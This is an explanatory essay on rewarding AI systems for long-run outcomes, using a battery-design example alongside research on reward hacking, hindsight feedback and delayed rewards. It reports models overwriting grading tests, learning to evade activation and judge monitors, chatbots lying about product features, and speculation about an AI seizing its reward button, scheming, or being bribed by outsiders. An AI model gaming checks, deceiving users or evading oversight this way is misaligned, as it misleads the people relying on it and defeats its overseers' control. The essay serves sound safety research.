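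Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it, and in longer sessions a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. If the same pattern holds for engineering, an AI will be more likely to cheat when the target is demanding, such as five years of battery life, than when it is easy.

A developer could use a monitor to detect cheating during training and deduct points for it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this with a small language model. In one setting, the model wrote code and could overwrite the tests that graded it, much like the coding model described earlier. (A model that writes its own tests, as in the MONA experiment, can write easy ones.) One kind of monitor read the model's internal activity, and another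 was a larger language model that judged its answers.

Simple penalties mostly failed. The monitors had looked accurate before training, but in most runs the model learned to cheat in ways they missed. It made its answers look more innocent to the judge and changed its internal activity so that the other monitor no longer detected the cheating.

Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Some of these worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A real monitor tends to misjudge the same kinds of answer each time, a pattern that a model can learn to exploit in training, whereas random mistakes have no such pattern. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating scored 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt.

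Adding easier problems to the training also reduced cheating, which fits the results from the games. Wong and colleagues used these findings to build better monitors for two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies. Some of these monitors brought cheating back down to its level before training. Monitoring can work, but a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. The same may be true of an acceptance test that has a good record with human engineers, because none of them went through thousands of rounds of training against it.

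### Whether checking is easier than making

A buyer can trust early tests more if the work is easier to check than to produce. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks checking is much easier in almost every field of research and development. People can recognise an important computer science paper that they could never have written, and physicists can confirm that a theory fits the data far more easily than they could have invented it. Christiano says the same of computer chips, especially if the buyer can run experiments on them, and of software if the checker can use the program, get a clear explanation of it and have the author write good tests.

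John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replies that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to ask, so buyers without that skill miss flaws they do not know to look for. His example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window while warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze from the machine and is satisfied. A second hose would avoid most of this problem, but manufacturers have little reason to add one if customers don't know that it matters. The two men have argued at length about how bad single-hose machines are and how well their energy ratings reflect the problem.

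Wentworth expects most household goods to have similar flaws. For instance, a badly positioned desk and screen can cause a sore neck hours later, and the owner may not realise why.

Christiano's side can best reply that hidden flaws do not make checking harder than making. Somebody who cannot tell what is wrong with a refrigerator is unlikely to build a better one from scratch. Christiano also argues that building a useless chip that fools careful experts would be harder than building a useful one. If somebody did build the deceptive chip, a buyer could follow a critic's explanation of why it was useless more easily than the designer could create the deception.

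Wentworth's strongest answer is that a buyer can check most of a product's properties and still get a bad product, because it can fail on a single essential property that is hard to check. He also rejects an argument from computer science based on NP, a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even when finding one appears to take extremely long. NP is defined to include only problems with quickly checkable solutions, and nobody knows how to express "the best refrigerator for me" as one.

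In the Volkswagen case, checking was far cheaper than designing a clean engine. A few researchers with portable instruments and three cars found a discrepancy that had gone unexplained for years. But regulators had not thought to check that way, and the company found it easier to fake a pass than to build a compliant car that would sell.

Christiano's view fits technologies whose important properties show up quickly under conditions that the checker can choose, such as the speed of a chip or the results of a calculation. Wentworth's fits products that do slow or unfamiliar harm. One example from the debate is hydrogenated vegetable oil, which people ate for decades before its danger to the heart became clear. Batteries and software belong partly in each group. A buyer can easily check a battery's capacity on the day of delivery, but not its capacity in year five. Users can soon see whether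 a program works, but Wentworth points out that they may forget to ask whether anyone else could modify it later. Poor code quality was one of the reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting working code.

For a buyer, it may be enough that checking a design is easier than making one. The housing company could not design a battery itself, so it may gain from buying one even with a few flaws. Checks used to reward an AI must meet a higher standard, because training also strengthens the design habits behind any flaw they miss.

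### A chemistry that suits the hot room

The ageing test in the company's plan assumes an activation energy of 0.6 eV, the figure that determines how much faster cells age at 55 °C than at 25 °C. Suppose the AI is choosing between two chemistries. Design A really has that activation energy, and at 25 °C it loses a fifth of its capacity in four and a half years. Design B wears out sooner, losing a fifth in three years, but heat affects it less because its activation energy is only 0.4 eV. If both fade at a steady rate and wear from charging is ignored, the results are as follows (all figures are illustrative):

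| Design | Capacity left after seven months at 55 °C | Test result | Capacity left after five years at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | Fail | 78% |
| B | 84% | Pass | 67% |

Design A is the better battery, but it fails the test. The test is accurate for A but puts design B through only about two and a half years of ageing, so B passes with capacity to spare.

The AI can arrive at design B without intending to deceive anyone. If it tries thousands of chemistries and earns a reward for each pass, those that respond weakly to heat will pass more often than their performance in use justifies, and training will make the AI more likely to propose similar ones. It could also choose B openly. If its instructions define success as 80% capacity after seven months at 55 °C, it may look for the cells that do best under those conditions and explain its choice to anyone who asks. A monitor that searches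 for signs of cheating would find none.

A human engineer could make the same mistake, but would probably try fewer chemistries and might have seen similar cells fail in use. Failures in use don't correct an AI whose reward comes only from the test.

The company can catch this error by also ageing some units of every new design at 45 °C. The comparison would reveal B's lower activation energy, and B would fail a test long enough to cover the full five years. But if the AI's later designs passed the improved test, they might still depend on another assumption, such as that the same reaction dominates in the laboratory and at home. If that assumption were wrong, the cells might spend years in ordinary rooms before anyone noticed.

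## What waiting for the real outcome adds

Design B, the chemistry that suited the hot room, passed its ageing test but would wear out too soon in ordinary homes. If the housing company waits and measures the 1,000 installed batteries, it will discover this without needing to understand activation energy. It also doesn't have to guess in advance that damp air might corrode the terminals, or that the battery's software might detect that it is being tested in a laboratory. Anything that makes the batteries fade, including causes nobody thought of, lowers the capacity the company measures in year five.

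This is the main argument for judging late. A second argument is that a judge who can see the outcome needs to rely less on what the AI says about its own work.

### Forecasts that the AI can influence

An overseer who scores the battery at delivery has to forecast how it will perform. That forecast draws heavily on material the AI supplies, such as its simulations, its explanation of the chemistry and its list of risks. The AI can therefore raise its score either by improving the battery or by making this material more persuasive.

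In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use two quantities to describe the problem. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects given what they believe after hearing from the AI. Hindsight value is the expected benefit given beliefs about the world that the AI's words did not shape.

Suppose a good battery is worth 1 to the housing company, a bad one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The AI's design has a 30% chance of being good. If the AI says so, the company declines to buy and gets 0. If the AI claims the chance is 90%, the company buys, expecting 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. An overseer who scores the AI on the day of the purchase gives the exaggeration 0.8 and the honest answer 0. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, the exaggeration scores −0.4 on average, so honesty scores better. The AI's words still affect the late score, but only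 through the decisions they lead to.

How long the overseer must wait depends on how much the later years matter. Liang and colleagues discount the future by multiplying the benefit at each step by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1. Suppose an overseer compares two AI systems after watching *N* steps of what follows. The part of the future that the overseer hasn't seen can change the difference between them by at most

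γ^(*N*+1) × (best − worst) / (1 − γ)

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest benefits possible in one step. With yearly steps, a γ of 0.8 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 4 with no waiting, 1.3 after five years and 0.4 after ten. But if the company cares almost as much about year twenty as about year one, its γ is close to 1 and the formula guarantees very little.

### Shoppers who rate advice before and after buying

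Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that give advice. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer at the time. In the study's alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a preference.

The main setting was an online shop, where a customer might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three televisions. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each, while the customer had to ask. Some features were marked as unspecified, so the chatbot could bluff about them. Two other settings replaced the products with restaurants and online courses.

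The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. It compared the service at two shops and chose the one it preferred, either right after the conversations or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further examples.

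They also measured how well the customer actually did, on a scale they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scores 1 and one that costs twice as much scores 0.5. They rescaled satisfaction ratings to the same −1 to 1 range for comparison.

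With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shop, Llama-2-7B finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97, which is close to the maximum, and an average true utility of −0.71, which means its advice left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the judge learned the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course settings, and in the shop with a different training algorithm.

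The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the larger one as the simulator, true utility was still 0.12. A poor simulator makes mistakes, but the chatbot can't bias them in its own favour through what it tells the customer.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and a return counted as regret.

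| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome barely differ, so a company that collected only these would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence that late feedback can correct a judge whom the AI has misled. It is much weaker evidence about rewarding an AI for what happens over five real years. The study's outcomes were simulated and arrived at once. The chatbot could mislead the customer about the television's resolution, but it could not change the resolution or the report of it. An AI whose reward depends on 1,000 real batteries may be able to influence both their performance and the readings.

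One of the study's failures can also occur when rewards depend on real outcomes. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only option A had them, and the customer bought it. The customer would find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, despite overpaying by $180. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full facts about every option, but in real life a buyer usually sees only the result of the choice they made. In 2032 the housing company will know whether its batteries lasted five years, but not whether another design would have lasted ten for the same price.

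### Drugs approved on early markers

Medicine has decades of experience with judging the same product early and late. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed companies to sell some drugs for serious diseases before anybody has shown that patients live longer or feel better. FDA's *Project Confirm* explains that a drug can qualify for this "accelerated approval" if it affects a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, the marker is usually whether tumours shrink. The company should then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. A battery's capacity after one year would be a similar marker for its capacity after five.

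FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 of these approvals through June 2025. Most are for cancers and blood diseases, where follow-up results are easiest to find. FDA reviewed 93 cancer indications (approved uses of a drug against a particular disease). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, companies had met the follow-up requirements for 51 of them (55%), in a median of 3.4 years. They had not completed the studies for another 37, and the other five had left the market.

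Meeting the requirements does not always mean that patients benefited. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) describes a study by Liu and colleagues of 46 cancer indications with more than five years of follow-up. FDA had converted 63% of them to regular approval, 22% had left the market, and 15% were still awaiting a decision. Only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit. RAPS reports that overall survival improved in 14 of the 29 converted indications.

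More than half of these indications, then, were approved on an early marker and had still not shown a benefit years later. Some of the drugs may still work, since an unfinished trial doesn't settle the question. Waiting several years helps only if somebody then measures what patients care about, and follow-up trials can fail to do this. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trials also relied on early markers.

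Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients would have lost if the FDA had made them wait. They studied 90 cancer indications and about 179,000 people who received the drugs early through Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Only 45% of these patients got a drug that improves overall survival, and 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access still added an estimated 76,000 years of life by 2022 and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the added years, and nobody could have been sure in advance which approvals those would be.

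Patients got those years because the FDA can allow a drug to be used before reaching a final verdict on it. The housing company can do the same by installing the batteries once they pass the acceptance tests and waiting until 2032 to decide the AI's score. The households then get their batteries right away, but they bear the risk that the design is bad.

But early use can make it harder to find out whether a technology works. FDA notes that patients may refuse to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo if they can already get the drug. Companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial on patients at an earlier stage of treatment, which doesn't test quite the same thing. The housing company will have a similar difficulty if it puts the new battery in every home, because it will have no homes without the battery for comparison.

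The wait can also vary widely. FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* lists the dates of accelerated and regular approval for each confirmed cancer indication. Imbruvica, a leukaemia drug, went from one to the other in less than six months in 2014. Clolar, for children with another kind of leukaemia, took more than 17 years, from December 2004 to July 2022.

### A billion dollars and a year's wait

A judge who waits for the outcome might also not need to understand the work. Steven Byrnes made this argument in a debate with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that people need good ways to evaluate an AI's work before they can safely delegate it. He accepts that some work has a measurable long-run result, such as whether a business strategy made money, but thinks training on such results is difficult, partly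 because they are scarce and slow to arrive.

Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people rarely need to evaluate the work itself. For example, a company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it has no new customers. He regards bridge designs as an exception, because the failure is far off and catastrophic.

Carlsmith asked whether Byrnes meant that people can evaluate almost everything by waiting for it to fail, except for bridges and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). For alignment, he added, the most important failure is an AI takeover, after which nobody could give a negative reward.

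*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that a person give an AI $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if the person can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, the person waits a year before pressing the button and uses the time to check for crime and other "funny business". The person alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI should ask in advance if it is unsure. According to Byrnes, the person needs no particular skill at overseeing an AI, only competent lawyers and accountants, and the extra year gives the police or an angry public time to expose hidden problems.

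The proposal makes good use of the evidence that waiting provides. Anyone can check whether the billion dollars is there, just as anyone with a meter can check whether a battery holds eight kilowatt-hours. But the lawyers and accountants must still judge what counts as funny business in how the AI got its result. Even with the extra evidence, they can miss a harm they don't know to look for. A year's wait also gives the AI no reason to avoid damage that will stay hidden for two years.

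People may also never notice a flaw. The owner of the single-hose air conditioner in Wentworth's example could use it for ten summers without discovering the flaw. Byrnes's example of a head of marketing is an easier case, because the company already knows that it wants customers and already counts them.

Byrnes himself calls the reward button "a terrible plan". It produces useful work only while the AI cannot seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it. Once the AI can, Byrnes expects it to take control of the button and get rid of anybody who might interfere. He admits that an AI able to earn a billion dollars on its own could probably do this already, and suggests a smaller project, such as a successful app, for anyone who finds the example implausible. He also doubts that the button would produce a solution to the alignment problem. The AI might offer a plan that convinces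 people but doesn't work, or might find it easier to subvert the arrangement than to solve the problem.

His argument is therefore about what late rewards can achieve with an AI that is still under control. It is fairly persuasive there, if the result is easy to measure and the serious failures show up before the person gives the reward.

### A thousand bridges and no collapse

Bridges show how badly waiting can work when failures are rare. Suppose a new bridge design collapses at a rate of once per 10,000 bridge-years, where one bridge standing for one year counts as one bridge-year. (This rate and the other bridge figures are illustrative.) Engineers build 1,000 bridges and watch them for five years, which gives 5,000 bridge-years and an average of half a collapse. If collapses are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of seeing none is

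(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The engineers will see no collapse about 61% of the time. Over a century, they should expect about ten collapses among the same 1,000 bridges.

Now suppose the AI earns its reward if no bridge falls in the first five years. The dangerous design would earn it about 61% of the time, and a design ten times safer about 95% of the time. Training would favour the safer design only weakly, because the dangerous one would usually get the full reward too. Five years without a collapse would also be weak evidence that a design is the safer one, and an engineer who started at even odds should move only to about three to two in favour of that.

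The engineers would need to observe the same 1,000 bridges for about thirty years, or 30,000 bridge-years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. The housing company has 1,000 batteries and the same five years, so if its design causes one fire per 10,000 battery-years, it also has a 61% chance of seeing no fires before it gives the reward.

Building more bridges reveals a danger only if it can cause a failure while the bridges are being watched. If a weld takes twenty years to crack, 100,000 bridges watched for five years will all stay up. The bridges may also all survive for the same lucky reason. If a region has no earthquake for five years, a thousand bridges there provide 5,000 bridge-years of evidence about traffic and weather, but almost none about earthquakes.

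A test at delivery can reveal more about dangers like these than years of use. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than traffic will put on it in decades, or shake a model of it as hard as an earthquake would. The housing company's overheating test likewise forces a failure that might not otherwise happen in any of its 1,000 homes before 2032.

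## Getting a late reward to the AI

Suppose the housing company wants the result from the 1,000 homes to count towards the AI's score. The AI finishes its design in 2027, and the count of working batteries arrives in 2032. The late score can change how a model designs its next battery, but it can affect the 2027 design only if the AI expected the score and cared about it while designing.

Developers have four ways to use the late result. They can wait for it and then train the AI, or give a provisional reward at delivery and correct it as readings arrive. They can also train a second program to predict the result and reward the AI based on the prediction, or promise a later reward to an AI that already wants one.

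### Waiting until 2032 and then training

To train on a late result, developers must keep a full record from 2027 of the request, everything the AI read and wrote, and the finished design. In 2032 they add the reward to the record and run the training algorithm. A common type of algorithm changes the model's parameters roughly like this:

change = step size × (reward − usual reward) × the direction that makes the recorded design more likely

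If the reward is 1 when a fleet meets its target and 0 when it doesn't, and earlier designs averaged 0.4, a success counts as +0.6 and makes the AI more likely to produce similar designs. A failure counts as −0.4 and makes similar designs less likely. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward comes after a minute or after five years, and the AI doesn't need to remember the job.

By 2032, however, the developers will probably have replaced the 2027 model. They could update the old model, which nobody uses any more, or train its successor on the old record. The successor would learn little from the 2027 design's score if it would never propose a similar design.

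This method uses the real result, including faults that nobody predicted, but it is slow. A developer who starts in 2027 and waits for each set of results before trying new designs will finish four rounds by 2047, and a hundred rounds would take five centuries. Carlsmith makes the same point in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. He writes that "there isn't enough time" to train an AI to raise a company's profits if developers wait a year before each reward.

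### One number for hundreds of choices

A battery design involves hundreds of choices, including the chemistry, the thickness of the electrodes, the seals, the cooling and the charging software. In 2032 the AI gets a single reward for all of them. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining how much each action contributed to an outcome. The most common method credits every action that came before the outcome. If the battery fails because its terminals corroded, training will also make the AI less likely to choose the same cooling system again, even though the cooling worked well.

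These mistakes average out over many designs, because good cooling will appear in more successes than failures, but this can take a very large number of designs. For example, suppose a better separator (the layer that keeps the electrodes apart) raises a design's chance of meeting the target from 50% to 55%. Developers would need about 1,600 designs with each separator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each design would also need its own fleet of batteries.

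Five years of weather and use make the problem harder. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two reasons why an outcome may come late. Success may depend on further actions, or it may depend on an early action that the learner has to find among later ones that hardly matter. Both apply to the battery. The chemistry is settled at delivery and takes years to show its effect, but a unit's life also depends on its installer, its owner and the weather, so the AI could get a low score for a good design.

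Even a simple game becomes harder to learn when the score arrives late. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a program moved a paddle to catch falling balls. A standard learning program mastered the game when it earned a point for each catch. When it received only the total after 20 balls, it averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps. Another version also learned to estimate which moments led to later reward, and it caught all 20 after 60 million steps. Its estimate jumped whenever it caught a ball, which gave it an immediate signal to learn from. Better methods can trace much of a late reward to the moments that led to it, but this one needed a great deal of practice, and a battery maker will never have millions of fleets to learn from.

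The housing company can learn more from each fleet by recording every unit's capacity, temperature and charging cycles. It can also have engineers open the failed units. If they find corroded terminals, developers can penalise the AI's choice of terminals without penalising its cooling design. This makes the reward much more informative, but also dependent on the engineers' diagnosis being right.

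### Testing fifty designs at once

The company could also install 50 designs in 20 homes each. If it spread each design evenly across the same towns, a hot summer would affect all 50 about equally, so the differences between their results would depend more on the batteries. The AI would have 50 results to learn from instead of one. But they would all arrive in 2032, and the AI would have chosen all 50 designs before learning from any of them.

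This is a problem because the company uses the results of one round to help decide what to try next. If all 50 designs corrode in their second year, nobody finds out which would have cracked in their fourth. The company has to fix the corrosion, install new batteries and wait again.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a learner that can run many trials at once but can change its approach only between rounds. For tasks with *H* successive steps, they show that in the worst case the number of rounds must be at least proportional to

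*H* / log_*d*(*NH*)

where *N* is the number of trials in each round and *d* is the number of features that describe the problem. More trials help, but only through the logarithm. With 10 features and 100 steps, going from 10,000 trials per round to 10 million lowers this expression only from about 17 to 11. The reason resembles the corroded batteries. A learner that cannot get through the early steps collects little evidence about the later ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of patients who abandon a treatment because its first stage doesn't work, which leaves doctors with too few cases to study the next stage.

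The result does not apply to a single choice whose consequences all become visible together. With enough homes, the company could try every possible battery in one round. But 20 yes-or-no design choices allow more than a million batteries, so 50 designs would cover a tiny fraction of them.

### Correcting a provisional reward

Instead of waiting five years, developers can reward the AI at delivery based on their best guess and revise the reward later. For example, design B passed the hot-room test but loses a fifth of its capacity in three years at room temperature. Based on the test, the developers might give the AI a reward of 0.8 in 2027. After a year in homes, the design's average capacity is about 93%, whereas a battery on course to keep 80% for five years would still have 96%.

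The developers can therefore lower the reward in 2028. If they cut it from 0.8 to 0, they can apply the difference, −0.8, to the recorded design using the same formula. The AI starts learning at delivery, and what it learns becomes more accurate as readings come in.

Some effects of the first reward remain after the correction. For a year, training has favoured chemistries like design B, the AI may have proposed more of them, and the company may have installed them. Developers must also keep the old records, continue measuring and decide which rewards to revisit. Early readings can correct only for problems that develop gradually. If a seal holds perfectly until it splits in year four, the provisional reward stays too high until then.

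### How far ahead training looks

If developers correct the reward for a 2027 job in 2032, events in 2032 can influence what the AI learns from that job. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the AI's training updates. If training runs from January to July, no update can depend on events more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most. It may be much shorter, for instance if every reward becomes final within an hour.

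Trainers usually use "episode" to mean a natural unit of work they have chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and they give a reward at the end of it. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. It often matches the incentivized episode, but experiments by David Krueger and colleagues have shown that it doesn't have to. Carlsmith advises developers to study the details of their training process and run experiments, because calling a unit of work an episode doesn't limit what training encourages.

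For the battery, the intuitive episode might be the two weeks between the company's request and delivery. If the developers correct the reward until 2032, the job still takes two weeks, but the incentivized episode lasts five years. If they correct rewards whenever they learn something new, the incentivized episode could last until training ends.

Even a long incentivized episode has an end. Carlsmith notes that an AI trained on results a month later gets no direct reward for caring about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and would usually score worse if it sacrificed this month's results for them. It could still acquire such a goal indirectly. In one of his examples, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal can earn just as much reward during those ten minutes. Carlsmith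 suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, since the AI gets more practice at reasoning about the distant consequences of its actions. He describes part of this view as a hazy intuition that he cannot really justify.

The length of incentivized episodes in practice depends on whether developers go back and correct old rewards. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a powerful AI on human feedback. She argues that if the staff discover bad behaviour and penalise it retroactively, the best strategy for a high score is to avoid anything people could catch and punish later, and she expects this to favour patience.

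Readers of the essay disagreed about whether developers would normally make such corrections. One thought that developers would find it easier to train an AI on near-term results, and that a company in a race would prefer the quicker method. Its AI would then be more short-sighted than the people running the company. Cotra replied that revising rewards is natural, and that developers would do it to improve all their scores, not only to punish bad behaviour. The company would lose no time, because it could give its best guess at the reward immediately, and its AI would become better at long-range planning. The reader agreed that this might make the AI care about outcomes months in the future.

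Cotra's argument is convincing for delays of days or months, when developers are probably still training the same model. It is weaker for a battery that has to be judged after five years, because developers would have to retrieve the old records and use them to train a successor.

In another exchange, a reader argued that an AI that had learned to care about not hurting people, rather than about its score, would not care whether somebody edited the score later. Cotra answered that late corrections would still favour any motive that leads to good late judgements, such as a desire for the corrected score or for something that depends on it. The reader accepted that the AI would learn to value longer-term things, but doubted that these would differ much from a long-term version of making people happy.

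A late reward for the battery would leave the same uncertainty about what the AI wants. An AI that wants long-lasting batteries and one that wants high readings in 2032 will earn the same score as long as making good batteries is the best way to get high readings.

### Rewarding a prediction

Spotify, the audio streaming company, wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later, so it uses a program that predicts this result early. If it waited 60 days for every result, it would never have complete data on newly released shows. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that learns from the full 60-day histories of older shows. For a new show, it estimates the eventual result and how uncertain that estimate is, then revises both as listening data comes in. The recommender draws a plausible value for each show from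 these estimates and picks the show with the highest value, so shows with uncertain prospects also get a chance.

In a large trial on Spotify's users, the method clearly outperformed a version that ignored the early data, and the company now uses the idea in a system that serves hundreds of millions of people. The method helps more when early data better predicts the final result. If early data doesn't help predict it at all, the mathematical guarantee is no better than for a system that waits for the final result, however many people receive recommendations on the first day.

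A battery predictor could combine forecasts with readings in a similar way. Say older batteries suggest that a new design will keep 80% of its capacity for five years, with a typical error of 8 percentage points, and the first year's readings project 67%, with an error of 6. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

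(80/8² + 67/6²) / (1/8² + 1/6²) ≈ 72%

The combined estimate is typically off by about 5 points (these figures are also illustrative). Developers could reward the AI at delivery based on the 80% forecast, and later use the new data to improve the predictor that scores its next designs.

The AI then learns what the predictor rates highly, which is useful only if the predictor is accurate. Spotify can collect a new set of full histories every two months, but a battery predictor needs batteries that are five years old, and no batteries with the newest chemistries are that old. The AI also has more freedom than Spotify's recommender, which chooses among shows that other people made. An AI that invents batteries can search for designs that the predictor overrates, much as the coding model in Wong and colleagues' study learned to cheat in ways its monitors missed.

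Developers may hope that quick rewards for promising work will produce an AI that aims for good results in year five. Carlsmith thinks they will feel more need for this as tasks get longer. For example, instead of waiting to see a company's profits, developers would reward actions that seem likely to raise them. The AI might learn only to satisfy the assessor. If it did learn to care about long-term profits, its goal would extend beyond its incentivized episode, and the short training would no longer limit how far ahead it looked.

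Carlsmith also worries that an assessor's judgement can miss differences between plans that a real result would show. Someone may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A reward based on events three years later could reflect that harm. Developers who rely on early assessments therefore have less control over which long-term goal the AI learns, and may accidentally give it one that leads it to scheme. He suggests that developers may instead build agents out of language models and include a long-term goal in their instructions, without training the agents on whether they achieve it.

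### Promising the AI a later reward

A promise can influence the battery design without any training. Suppose the company tells the AI in 2027 that it will get something it wants in 2032 if the batteries last. If the AI believes this and cares about 2032, it has a reason to design a good battery now. Byrnes's reward button depends on a similar motive. But the promise doesn't change the AI's parameters, so the next model will be no better at designing batteries unless the company also trains it on the result.

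The company also has to know what the AI wants, and training an AI with rewards doesn't guarantee that it wants rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues are developing a way to measure how far a model is seeking reward, which the company would need to know before relying on a promise of later reward.

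The AI must also believe the promise. Much of the discussion of this problem concerns AIs whose goals conflict with those of their developers. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes paying such an AI, while it is still too weak to take over, to help make later systems safe. Redwood regards credible commitment as a fundamental difficulty. Its *Being honest with AIs* attributes this to people controlling so much of what an AI sees and remembers that it cannot easily check what they tell it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* recommends explaining the situation to AIs and offering them compensation and alternatives to working for people.

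A five-year promise is especially hard to make credible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete soon over trying to make long-term commitments more credible. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* lists two further open problems: how to check that the AI did its part and what to pay it. Checking is easier for a battery than for most safety work, because a meter can show whether the battery lasted. But the AI still has to trust that the company will exist in 2032, and that it will read the meter honestly and pay.

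An AI that responds to the company's promise may also respond to other people's. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that outsiders might use remote incentives to influence reward-seeking systems without breaking into the developer's project. For example, a rival manufacturer could promise the AI a larger reward for a battery that fails. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds the more speculative possibility that AIs looking far ahead might help other AIs seize power because they expect those AIs to reward them afterwards.

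### Where results return quickly

Online products such as recommender systems and chatbots can collect clicks and other reactions almost immediately, and developers widely use this feedback for training. But Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, point to ample evidence that better short-term feedback doesn't necessarily bring the long-term results developers want, such as users who stay with the service. They identify the difference in timescales as a key obstacle, because a system constantly chooses new rankings while its developers learn much later who stayed. A 60-day measure like Spotify's is therefore long for this industry, though short enough for the company to collect several sets of results a year.

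Laboratories can also return results quickly enough for repeated rounds of learning. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that searches for new treatments. It proposes biological targets and designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) to act on them. Robots make the peptides, and automated and manual tests measure their effects. The system uses the results to choose its next targets, tests and designs. After five rounds, it had turned its findings into a general rule for designing peptides. A system can thus learn from experiments by revising its written knowledge, even if nobody turns the results into a reward and retrains the model.

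These loops are fast because they stop at laboratory measurements. Finding out whether a peptide helps patients would take years of trials. Yang and colleagues also point out that a final answer can be a poor guide to the value of research. For instance, a negative result may save months of work, but developers can credit it only if they have a record of how it changed the investigation.

In some fields, the long-term aim provides no usable reward for an experiment. Sergei Kalinin and Mahshid Ahmadi, materials scientists at the University of Tennessee, describe this problem in their chapter of *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory may work on solar cells because society wants to limit climate change. That requires more solar power, which requires cheap and stable materials. An automated laboratory cannot use any of these aims to score a sample it has just made.

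The laboratory has to score something it can measure instead. It could use one X-ray pattern to score the spacing of the atoms, the amount of disorder or the presence of impurities, and each score would lead to different experiments. Kalinin and Ahmadi call a reward weak if too many candidates get the maximum score, and misaligned if it only partly matches the property people want. For example, a low free energy suggests that a material is stable, but many materials without the lowest energy also last a long time. A laboratory that rewarded only low energy would reject them.

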